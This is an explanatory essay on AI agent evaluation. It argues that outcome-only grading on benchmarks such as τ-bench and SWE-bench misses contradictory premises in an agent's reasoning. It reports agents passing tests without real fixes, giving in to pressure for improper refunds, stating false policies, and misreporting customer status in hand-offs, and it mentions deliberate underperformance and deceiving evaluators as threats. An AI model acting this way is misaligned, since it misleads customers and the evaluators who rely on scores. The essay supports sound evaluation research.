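# Why grading only an AI agent's decisions misses contradictions in its reasoning

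## What do agent evaluations grade, and what do they leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search or a database query and reading the results before it continues. Companies use agents to fix software, serve customers and operate computers, and they rely heavily on benchmark scores to decide whether an agent is ready for such work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a grading procedure, and most of these procedures check only what the agent decided or produced. Agents also write down their reasons as they work, and those reasons can contradict one another even when every decision earns full marks.

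One attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end, is a *run*. The record of what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step is the *trace*. A task from a customer-service benchmark makes the remaining terms concrete. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put agents to work in a simulated shop where a second language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more. A trace might look like this (the steps are made up; the shop's rules and the two amounts come from the benchmark):

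1. The agent looks up her order and finds that the shop has delivered it.
2. It checks the prices and works out that the return would give her back 54.04 dollars and the exchange would save her 41.64.
3. It writes that the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose, and that the return saves more. It tells her both amounts and asks her to confirm the return.
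4. She agrees, and the agent calls the tool that returns the water bottle.

The agent makes a *decision* when it picks the return over the exchange. A decision is a step where the agent commits to one action or answer among several. The reasons it writes in step 3 are its *rationale*. A rationale rests on *premises*, which are single claims of fact or rule. The three premises here are the one-per-order rule and the two amounts.

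### Grading the end of a run

Outcome grading scores what the agent decided or produced, not its reasons. This usually means checking the final state after the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

For code, the evidence is usually a set of tests that the agent does not see. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub, gives the agent a description of the problem and a copy of the software from before the fix. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the grading service then applies the agent's patch and the developers' tests to the old copy and runs the tests. The agent succeeds only if the tests that used to fail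 now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. A partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a patch that does not apply all count equally as failures.

Such a grade is only as good as the tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The tests covered only the case in which both inputs had missing values, so a wrong patch passed. According to an earlier audit that the paper cites, agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, two subsets of the benchmark, without fixing the reported problem. Better tests would fix this, but they still wouldn't grade the agent's reasons.

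Customer-service benchmarks compare databases instead. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the shop's policy and the customer's wishes allow exactly one final state of the database. The score is a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Mei Davis's run passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in the agent's messages to her. The agent may look things up in any order, and the conversation may go off topic. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run, since the agent could produce the same database by issuing the return without asking for the confirmation that the policy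 requires. The benchmark supports extra checks on actions and messages, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that in most tasks they don't count toward the main score. Agents that operate a desktop computer are graded similarly. Their runs can last hundreds of steps, but *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) observes that the original OSWorld benchmark inspects only the final state of the machine.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this way of grading with simplicity, objectivity and easy comparison between models. A program does the checking, so grading a thousand runs takes little effort and the same run gets the same grade each time. Its tolerance for different routes matters at least as much. Engineers at Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did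 not foresee. They advise developers that it is often better to grade what the agent produced, "not the path it took". *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises evaluations that compare a trace with a single reference path, because they penalise legitimate alternatives. But Anthropic's guide also tells developers to read traces regularly, and its sample grading schemes combine tests with a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output or trace.

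### Grading each decision

A single grade at the end of a long run doesn't show where it went wrong, so some evaluations compare each decision with a reference answer. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) uses environments that supply a reference action for every state, including states the model reaches only after a mistake, so each step is graded even when the model has strayed from the reference route. Where several actions are equally good, scoring by agreement with the reference understates the quality of the step. *System1-Arena* (2026) includes a test that uses single decisions from recorded runs. The model receives a fixed state and history and picks an answer, and the grader compares it with a reference without continuing the run.

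*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) writes the idea down in general form. Suppose an agent makes $M$ decisions, and let $\theta_i$ be 1 if decision $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quality of the agent over the run is then

$$\theta_* = \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\,\theta_i$$

where $c_i$ is the weight of decision $i$. Setting every weight to $1/M$ gives the share of decisions that were right.

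Grading each decision gives more detail than grading the whole run, and the two grades can disagree, since an agent may recover from a bad step or fail the task because of one bad step among forty. But with fixed weights, two runs that contain the same decisions get the same $\theta_*$ whatever the agents wrote. The definition allows weights that depend on the entire trace, so the agents' reasons could in principle affect the score, but the simple weights that the paper offers just count right decisions. The Jev experiments have no written reasoning to leave out, because the model picks from a list of legal actions and never plans in text.

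Suppose the agent in Mei Davis's run had falsely written that the shop never exchanges furniture, and had quoted both amounts only because she asked for them. It would still choose the return, that decision would still match an answer key, the database would end up the same, and the score would be 1.

### Process grading began in mathematics

Process grading scores the steps and reasons that led an agent to its result. The current form of the comparison with outcome grading comes from research on training language models to solve math problems, where graders can check the steps of a written solution separately from its final answer.

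In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version of their model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. Annotators then checked the steps in 200 solutions per model that had reached the correct answer. The *trace error rate*, the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step, was 19.8% for the model trained on final answers and 11.4% for the model trained on full solutions.

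Those two figures are noisy. The first drops to 7.9% if both annotators have to agree that there is a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The second ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% on the same basis, so the two ranges overlap. Still, the paper gives a clear example of such an error. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model reached the right answer, 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The best system in the paper had a trace error rate of 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result.

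That system relied heavily on a reward model, a second model that learns to score solutions. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more often with human judgments of the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right number. The warning matters for agents because one that must either grant or refuse a refund is much more likely to be right for a wrong reason than a model that must produce exactly 12. Uesato and colleagues generally recommend relying on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and using process feedback elsewhere.

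About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more human feedback. Labellers marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the team used about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions to train a reward model to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. The solution it picked had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and it beat a reward model trained on final answers however many attempts they chose from. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9% and the model trained on final answers scored 63.8%.

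Lightman and colleagues judged success by the final answer, so their result shows that feedback on steps helps a system find right answers, but it is not an estimate of how often right answers rest on bad reasoning. They do say that final-answer checks misgrade such solutions, and a smaller experiment supports this to some extent. When they trained reward models on verdicts about whole solutions, using their step-by-step grader for those verdicts worked noticeably better than simply checking answers. They attributed the difference to right answers with wrong reasoning.

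Since then, researchers have cut the cost of step labels by inferring them from the results of sampled continuations or from formal proof tools, as *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts. They have also applied the method to agents, where *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Grading steps with labels estimated this way is still a form of outcome grading.

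### The case for reading traces

Evaluations that look inside an agent's run have mostly examined its actions. *GroundEval* (2026) describes existing benchmarks of this type as concerned with tool use and progress: whether the agent chose the right tool, passed it the right arguments and called tools in the right order. Its own method also checks things such as what evidence the agent had access to. It deliberately does not evaluate private reasoning, because a written rationale may not reflect what produced the decision.

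In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent argument for looking beyond pass rates. They define log analysis as the systematic study of a run's inputs, its trace, and its result and grade. They describe three ways pass rates mislead. First, a score can misstate what the agent is able to do. It can be too high because a coding agent found the future fix in the repository's version history, or too low because the grader has a bug. Second, an accurate score can still predict little about real use, for example because the benchmark ignores whether code is readable enough to maintain. Third, a good score can hide harmful behaviour during the run, such as skipping a required confirmation.

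Their case study covers 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They searched the traces for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used these to write a rubric for two judge models, then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They report pass^5, an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

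That correction is striking, but it works in only one direction. The rubric had the judge models set aside any run that had passed, so they looked for undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. The judges also flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 identified by hand.

Another test used 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Outcome grading would normally catch an improper refund because it changes the database, but the score doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of failure. That difference would matter to a company choosing between the two models.

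Kirgis and colleagues also address the objection that outcomes are what matter in the real world, so a success by an unforeseen shortcut is still a success, and developers can test for dangerous behaviour separately. They reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to look at patterns of behaviour across runs to judge whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the tools, the environment or the model. They add that some risks don't affect the outcome. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it.

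The second answer seems hard to dispute. The first depends on how well a trace's contents predict later behaviour, which the case study does not measure because nobody observed these agents working at a real airline's service desk. The authors' claim that some of them would fail badly there is an inference, though a reasonable one.

The paper lists 15 threats, including shortcuts, tampering with the grader, deliberate underperformance, faulty grading, missing tools, refusals, harmful mistakes and broken constraints, but not contradictory premises. The nearest entry, "dangerous reasoning patterns", concerns what an agent considers doing, such as underperforming on a test. It doesn't cover whether the agent's claims are consistent. The contradictions that the paper does describe are between two sets of instructions that an agent received, or between the answer key and the airline's policy,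 and none are between two of the agent's own claims.

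## How can every decision be right when the premises contradict?

Suppose that a shop promised a parcel for 5 March 2026 and that the carrier delivered it on 3 March. On 28 March the customer asks an agent for two things: to send the item back, and to receive the credit that the shop pays for late deliveries. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The agent deals with the requests one after the other:

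1. It approves the return, because delivery was on 3 March, 25 days ago.
2. It refuses the credit, because delivery was on 20 February, before the promised date.

Both decisions are right, so outcome grading gives the run 2 out of 2. But the parcel arrived only once, so the agent's two arrival dates form a *contradiction*, a set of premises that cannot all be true.

The false date changes neither decision because each depends only on which side of a cutoff the delivery date falls. Approving the return is right for any delivery from 26 February onwards, and refusing the credit is right for any delivery up to 5 March. If the agent had used 20 February for both requests, it would have counted 36 days and wrongly refused the return. It got full marks because it happened to use the false date only for the credit, where the true date leads to the same answer.

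### A score with no place for reasons

The same thing can happen under any score of this type. Number the decisions in a run from 1 to $n$. For decision $i$, let $s_i$ be the situation (the facts of the case and the rules that apply), $d_i$ what the agent decided, and $r_i$ its rationale. Outcome grading gives each decision a mark $g(s_i, d_i)$ and averages the marks:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(s_i, d_i)$$

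The right-hand side doesn't include the rationale $r_i$, so two runs with the same situations and decisions get the same score even if the rationales are consistent in one and contradictory in the other. Having $g$ mark out of ten instead of one, or writing the answer key more carefully, doesn't change this. A longer test helps only if the contradiction eventually leads to a different decision.

*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* illustrates its score with a coding agent that pushes changes to a live system. The agent's quality is the number of its changes that are safe improvements, judged by results such as user engagement and crashes. The agent could justify one change by claiming that most users are on phones and the next by claiming that most are on desktop computers. Both changes would still count if the results improved.

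This doesn't imply that contradictions are common. A contradiction does lower the score when its false premise leads to a wrong decision. But the score falls by the same amount as for any other wrong decision, so a reader still can't tell from the score that the agent contradicted itself.

*BOW* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason before they predict the next word, proves a related result. If the reward depends only on the predicted answer and the correct one, a model can get the highest possible reward with arbitrary reasoning, even reasoning unrelated to the input. The theorem shows only that such solutions exist, so how often training produces them has to be measured.

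Finding the contradiction requires reading the rationales as well as the decisions. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, explain why this is so for judges. They imagine a small state whose only judge, Liza, recites the full facts of each case and then announces the result, for example that a landlord must pay a certain sum or owes nothing. Since no two cases have exactly the same facts, it is hard to see how her rulings could ever be inconsistent. Real judges also give reasons, which specify the circumstances that matter and the result that follows from them. A reason therefore applies to other cases too, and two reasons can require different results in the same circumstances.

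The agent's decisions about the parcel are like Liza's rulings. Approving the return and refusing the credit are compatible, because a delivery on any day from 26 February to 5 March would justify both, and only the dates the agent wrote down conflict.

### Checking one rationale at a time

One remedy is to have a judge model read each rationale. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) does this for models that decide whether code meets its requirements. GPT-4o receives each verdict and its rationale and labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. It is instructed to ignore whether the code is correct and look only for mismatches between the two, such as a "no" verdict followed by an argument that the code is fine.

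That check is sensible for its purpose, but the parcel run would pass it twice. A delivery 25 days ago supports approving the return, and a delivery on 20 February supports refusing the credit.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also looks for contradictions within single rationales. Its agents choose between waiting and eating, and a rationale counts as self-contradictory if it contains statements in favour of both. Among agents that failed the task, 0.43% of rationales contradicted themselves in the quarter with the fewest reasoning words (those that mark a cause, condition or contrast) per hundred words, compared with 1.89% in the quarter with the most. The paper concludes that more reasoning goes with more inconsistency, but the correlation is tiny (0.040), and the measure might also count rationales that fairly weigh both options. It also leaves out conflicts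 between one rationale and the next.

Those conflicts need their own check because two sets of premises can each be consistent and still contradict each other when combined. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes two possibilities when an inconsistent set of claims is split in two. Either one part is already inconsistent, or the conflict involves claims from both parts. In the second case, each part passes when checked separately, and no way of combining the two results will reveal the conflict.

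*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found a similar conflict in a language model's responses about whether to show leniency to a remorseful employee whose repeated violations met the criteria for dismissal. The researchers translated several responses into modal logic, which can express what is obligatory or permitted. One response treated strict adherence to company policy as the only morally right course, which implied not exploring alternatives. Another made exploring alternatives an obligation. A manager could hold either position, but holding both would be contradictory.

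### Checking pairs

Comparing every premise with every other premise would catch the two delivery dates. It would still miss some contradictions. Suppose that an agent makes three decisions about an order, and that their rationales contain one premise each:

- The customer changed the address before the shop dispatched the parcel (*a* before *b*).
- The shop dispatched the parcel before the payment cleared (*b* before *c*).
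- The payment cleared before the customer changed the address (*c* before *a*).

Any two of these can be true together. The order *a*, *b*, *c* satisfies the first two, *b*, *c*, *a* satisfies the last two, and *c*, *a*, *b* satisfies the first and third. All three together would put the change of address before itself.

Checking premises three at a time would catch this contradiction, but the same construction works with any number of events. Suppose *k* events form a ring, with each one before the next and the last before the first. Any *k* − 1 of these premises describe an ordinary sequence. The contradiction needs all *k*, so checking *k* − 1 at a time misses it. He and colleagues call such a group a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any single claim makes it consistent. The two delivery dates are a minimal unsatisfiable subset of size two.

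He and colleagues also give an example in which every premise matters to the answer. In plain terms, each premise records whether a lamp changed state between one day and the next, and a final premise states that the lamp ended in its original state. The premises are consistent if the number of changes is even and contradictory if it is odd. Altering a single daily record flips the answer, so a reader who skips one can't tell whether the premises are consistent.

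Pairwise checks also produce more false alarms as the number of premises grows. A run with 50 premises contains 1,225 pairs. If a judge model wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of the consistent pairs, it will produce about 12 false alarms for a run with no contradiction. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) notes that the chance of reporting at least one inconsistency rises with the number of statements, and proposes training a model to score the whole set instead.

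Logically, one check of the whole set is enough, because premises that can all be true together contain no contradictory group of any size, but that check is hard to do reliably. He and colleagues describe asking a language model about every claim at once as brittle when the set is large. Practical methods either break the problem up more cleverly or give the premises to a logic solver.

### What a key for premises would catch

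If two premises contradict each other, at least one of them is false. A grader with the correct answer for every premise would mark 20 February as wrong without comparing it with anything. So the argument about $g(s_i, d_i)$ doesn't rule out catching contradictions by grading, but the grader has to check premises, and most answer keys cover only decisions.

Some answer keys also cover the reasoning. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) gives its judge model a list of the facts that matter in each task, a reference version of the reasoning and the correct verdict. The judge model reads the agent's full reasoning and scores it from 0 to 1, and the top mark requires the right issue, specific evidence and sound logic. Two experts also rated a sample of 100 tasks by hand, including whether the facts the agent cited were there. Both rated a fifth of the sample, and they agreed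 closely on it (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

With a key like that, the parcel run would lose marks for its second rationale, since any reasonable list of facts would include the delivery date. But someone has to write the list for every task, and agents can also base a decision on claims that the list's author didn't foresee, such as the order in which a payment and a change of address happened.

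A consistency check doesn't need such a list. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues for this kind of evaluation in a related problem, judging choices under uncertainty without an answer key. An evaluator who names a theory of good decisions can still check whether the choices fit together as that theory requires. For premises, the standard is ordinary logic plus some background facts, which need care. The two delivery dates conflict only because a parcel arrives once. If the shop had split the order into two parcels, both dates could be true.

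The price is that the check can't find a false premise that the agent uses consistently. The parcel case has enough room to show how the three kinds of grading differ:

| Delivery date used for the return | Delivery date used for the credit | Decisions right | Premises consistent | Premises true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 3 March | 2 of 2 | Yes | Both |
| 3 March | 20 February | 2 of 2 | No | One |
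| 1 March | 1 March | 2 of 2 | Yes | Neither |
| 20 February | 20 February | 1 of 2 | Yes | Neither |

The agent that writes 1 March both times is wrong about the delivery but makes every decision correctly, so only an answer key for the premises would catch its error. In Kornhauser and Sager's terms, its reasoning is consistent but not *sound*, because soundness also requires correct premises. Outcome grading faults only the agent that relies on 20 February throughout, even though it is the more consistent of the two agents that used that date. That seems to me the wrong result if the aim is to find out which agent has lost track of the facts, though it's the right one for the customer who wants to return the item.

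### Courts have a similar problem

Sensible answers to separate questions can form an inconsistent set. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) illustrates this with an example from legal scholarship that goes back to Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it.

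| | The contract forbade the action | The defendant did it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the law requires a "yes" in the last column if the other two are "yes". In this *doctrinal paradox*, the verdict depends on whether the court votes on the conclusion or on the questions that lead to it.

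The paradox has the same structure as the three premises about the order. List notes that majorities can produce an inconsistent set only where some minimal contradiction has three or more statements. Two statements aren't enough because any two majorities of the same court share at least one judge, who would have to accept both halves of the contradiction. Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, is another instance. These preferences form a cycle, as do the events that each come before the next.

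The agent's contradiction resembles a court's but has a different source. A court's contradiction arises from adding up the votes of several people who each reason consistently, whereas a single agent wrote both dates. The two dates also conflict without a third premise. A system in which several agents vote separately on each premise would be closer to the court.

Courts can also tolerate the result. In another of Kornhauser and Sager's cases, a convicted defendant appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. One judge accepts only the confession complaint, another only the jury complaint, and the third rejects both. Each complaint fails by two votes to one, yet two of the three judges think the defendant deserves a remedy. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that this threatens a court less than it would a company or a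 city council. Many courts publish the judges' separate reasons along with the outcome. The outcome settles the case, and the answers to the separate questions can still shape the law. Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993) recommends that judges who face the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method of voting should decide the case.

The agent has no comparable option. The parcel arrived on one day, and no choice of procedure makes both dates usable. If the customer next asks how many days are left to return a second item from the same parcel, the agent has to pick one date.

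### When a conflict is not an error

A checker that flagged every pair of conflicting sentences in a trace would penalise good reasoning, most importantly when the agent changes its mind. For example, an agent might first write that delivery was on 20 February because the customer mentioned that date, then look up the carrier's record and write that delivery was on 3 March after all. Both dates are in the trace, but the agent has withdrawn the first. This is a *revision*, a change of premise that the agent states and justifies, usually with new evidence.

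Kornhauser and Sager make the same distinction for legal rules. Inconsistency is *concurrent* when two contradictory rules are in force at once, and they presume that only error can explain it. It is *consecutive* when a judge replaces one rule with a contradictory one, which can be deliberate and well founded. In their example, *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.*, Judge Skelly Wright departed from settled landlord-tenant law to bring leases into line with the rest of contract law.

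To tell a revision from a contradiction, a checker has to record when the agent adopts and drops each premise, and compare only premises held at the same time. It should also look at earlier decisions, because a revision can remove the basis for them. An agent that changes the date from 3 March to 20 February and gives a reason, even a bad one, has not contradicted itself, but it should reopen its decision to approve the return, which relied on the old date. In the original run, the agent used another date without comment. Even if a new record had turned up in between, nobody reading its rationales could tell which date it accepted.

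Suppositions need similar care. An agent may write, "Suppose the parcel arrived on 20 February. Then the return period ended on 22 March. But the carrier's record shows 3 March, so the customer is still in time." The agent never claims that the parcel arrived on 20 February, nor does it claim a date is correct when it only attributes that date to the customer. The framework from He and colleagues can handle this because it checks consistency within *scopes*, which are groups of claims that should hold together. A supposition and what follows from it can form one scope, and the premises the agent relies on can form another.

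Different reasons for the same decision may also be harmless. The agent could refuse the credit because the parcel was early and later add that the customer's discount plan excludes such credits. Either reason would be enough, and both can be true. A checker that required the same reason every time would report a fault here, even though the second reason gives the decision more support.

Conflicting duties also differ from contradictory premises. Kornhauser and Sager point out that a landlord can sign one agreement to do something and another not to do it. The landlord cannot keep both agreements, but the statements describing them are both true. Likewise, an agent can hold commitments that it cannot all keep in a particular case. It can also break a commitment that it still holds, which is *drift* and needs a different test.

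### Premises held only as probable

The hardest objection comes from philosophy, where many have concluded that a rational person can hold beliefs that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces the argument through two puzzles. One is Henry Kyburg's 1961 example of a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. If a probability of 0.99 is enough for rational belief, it is rational to believe of any given ticket that it will lose. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, which makes 101 rational beliefs that cannot all be true.

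The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, needs no numerical threshold. Makinson quoted the preface of a mathematics textbook by Raymond Wilder, who apologised for the errors in it. Wilder had good reason to believe each statement in the book, and also to believe that at least one was false, since authors usually make mistakes. A later reprint did contain three pages of corrections. It would be strange to call either belief irrational.

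Kyburg rejected the principle that someone who rationally believes two things separately may rationally believe them together. If he was right, a contradiction among an agent's premises is not automatically a fault. For example, a long trace might contain hundreds of well-supported premises and end with a remark that there is surely a mistake somewhere. A strict consistency check would flag that remark, even though it is probably reasonable.

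The reply is to check uncertain premises as probabilities rather than as simply true or false. Suppose Wilder's book contained 300 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent. The chance that the book had no errors would be only about 5%. It is therefore consistent to be highly confident in each statement and also highly confident that the book contains an error.

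This doesn't excuse every contradiction, and a short calculation shows why. In a contradiction with $k$ members, at least one premise is false whatever the facts turn out to be. If $p_i$ is the agent's confidence in premise $i$, the chances of being false must therefore add up to at least 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i) \geq 1$$

If the agent is equally confident in all $k$ premises, that confidence can be at most $1 - 1/k$. For the 100 lottery tickets, given that one must win, the limit is 0.99, the confidence that Kyburg's rule required. The limit is about 0.67 for the three premises about the order of events and 0.5 for the two delivery dates.

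The preface paradox is a much better defense of large, diffuse contradictions than of small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar answer on Kyburg's behalf, that people can tolerate an inconsistency spread over a large body of claims but are bothered by one confined to a few. No coherent set of probabilities makes both delivery dates more likely than not, yet the agent relied on each without qualification.

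This is harder to apply to real traces, because an agent may write "probably" or "it appears that" without giving a number, and a checker then has to guess how confident the agent was. The guess hardly matters when two premises contradict each other, since relying on both means treating each as more likely than not. When the contradiction is spread across fifty premises, a small difference in confidence decides whether anything is wrong. The agent could reasonably hold all fifty at 97% confidence each, but not at 99%.

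## How often do passing runs contain faulty reasoning?

Published estimates range from less than 1% of right answers to 78% of successful runs. The studies use different tasks, models and definitions of a fault. Researchers have counted broken company policies, wrong steps in a calculation, and arguments that lead to a different answer from the one the model gave. A run can have any of these faults without containing a contradiction like the one between the two delivery dates, so each figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a fault and who or what did the grading.

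### Successful runs that broke the rules

Kirgis and colleagues searched the airline tasks of τ-bench for runs that had failed undeservedly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, searched the same benchmark for runs that had passed undeservedly. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then acted as the judge model. It read the whole conversation together with the company's policy and the answer key, and compared four pairs of things:

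- *Data read and data told.* An agent that looks up a fare of 200 dollars and quotes 150 fails this check.
- *Policy and statement.* Kimi-K2-Thinking failed it by telling a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that the airline's policy doesn't contain.
- *Policy and action.* Mistral-Large-3 failed it by offering a 100-dollar certificate to a customer who didn't qualify for one.
- *Claim and action.* An agent fails if it says that it has done something but never makes the tool call.

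The judge model also checked whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Cao and colleagues call a run a *corrupt success* if the benchmark gives it full marks but it fails at least one of the six checks. In the table, a clean success passes all six, and pass^4 is the estimated chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all four of four attempts.

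| Model and tasks | Successes | Clean successes | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
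| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Counting the violations also changes the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scores 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% under the benchmark's own scoring, but they score 16% and 27%, respectively, when violations count. A shop choosing between them by the published score would pick the model that misinforms customers more often.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 124 of them. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's airline figure only from 27% to 25%. They did not check every corrupt success from the retail tasks, although people confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 of the judge model's assessments. Reading only the flagged runs can't reveal violations that the judge model missed, so the true shares could be higher.

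The benchmark caused some of the recorded failures. In one run, the simulated customer confirmed a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no turn left to make the booking. The run passed only because the booking was never made. The airline's policy allowed it, but the answer key treated any change to the database as a failure.

Other cases are plainly the agent's fault. A customer named Mei Brown claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The colleague might well pay her because of that summary, but GPT-5 got full marks because it had looked up the profile and hadn't changed the database. The summary contradicted the profile, but a check that only compared the agent's premises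 with each other would miss this, because the agent had consistently treated her as a Gold member since it first offered her a certificate.

A run by Kimi-K2-Thinking comes closer to a contradiction. The agent moved a customer to the right flight, which left at 23:00, but told him it left at 5 p.m. According to Cao and colleagues, the agent had converted the time correctly in its reasoning but wrote a different one in its message.

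The checks caught this only because the wrong time reached the customer. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method audits behaviour and can't find flawed inference behind a correct output. In the parcel example, telling the customer that delivery was on 20 February would fail the first check. If the agent used that date only in its reasoning and refused the credit without stating it, it could pass all six checks.

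### Voiding a run or averaging its marks

The drop from 79% to 58% depends on *gating*, a scoring rule under which a single violation voids the success. Let $U$ be 1 if the benchmark passes the run and 0 otherwise, and let $I_1$ to $I_6$ be the results of the six checks, each 0 or 1. The gated score is their product:

$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6$$

Averaging the checks can give two agents the same score when gating, which counts a run only if it passes every check, would not. Suppose two agents each complete ten successful runs, and each run is graded on six checks. The first agent fails one check in each of six runs, and the second fails all six checks in a single run. Both pass 54 of the 60 checks, or 90%, but gating leaves the first agent with four successes and the second with nine.

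The case for gating is that good marks elsewhere don't make up for some violations. For example, Mistral-Large-3 answered every question but charged a customer 209 dollars after the customer had agreed to 69. But the gate also voids a run in which Kimi-K2-Thinking said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and left out the exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues list treating all violations equally as a limitation of their method and suggest weighting them by risk.

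Gated scores also fall as the number of checks grows. An agent that passes each of six checks 95% of the time, independently of the others, keeps $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of its successes. That is close to GPT-5's result, although GPT-5's failures were concentrated in the two policy checks. An agent can therefore pass about 95% of the checks and still have 27% of its successes classed as corrupt.

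GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking have since given way to newer versions, some of which appear in a 2026 benchmark that averages instead. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, on 320 tasks in fields such as finance, law and travel. Claude Opus 4.8 graded every turn of each run on four qualities: whether the agent was pursuing a relevant goal ($g$), how efficiently it worked ($e$), how well it used the information it had ($i$) and whether it verified its results ($v$). Each lies between 0 and 1, and the score for a turn is

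$$g \times (0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v)$$

The process score is the average over all turns. A run passes only if it scores at least 0.75 for the result and at least 0.60 for the process.

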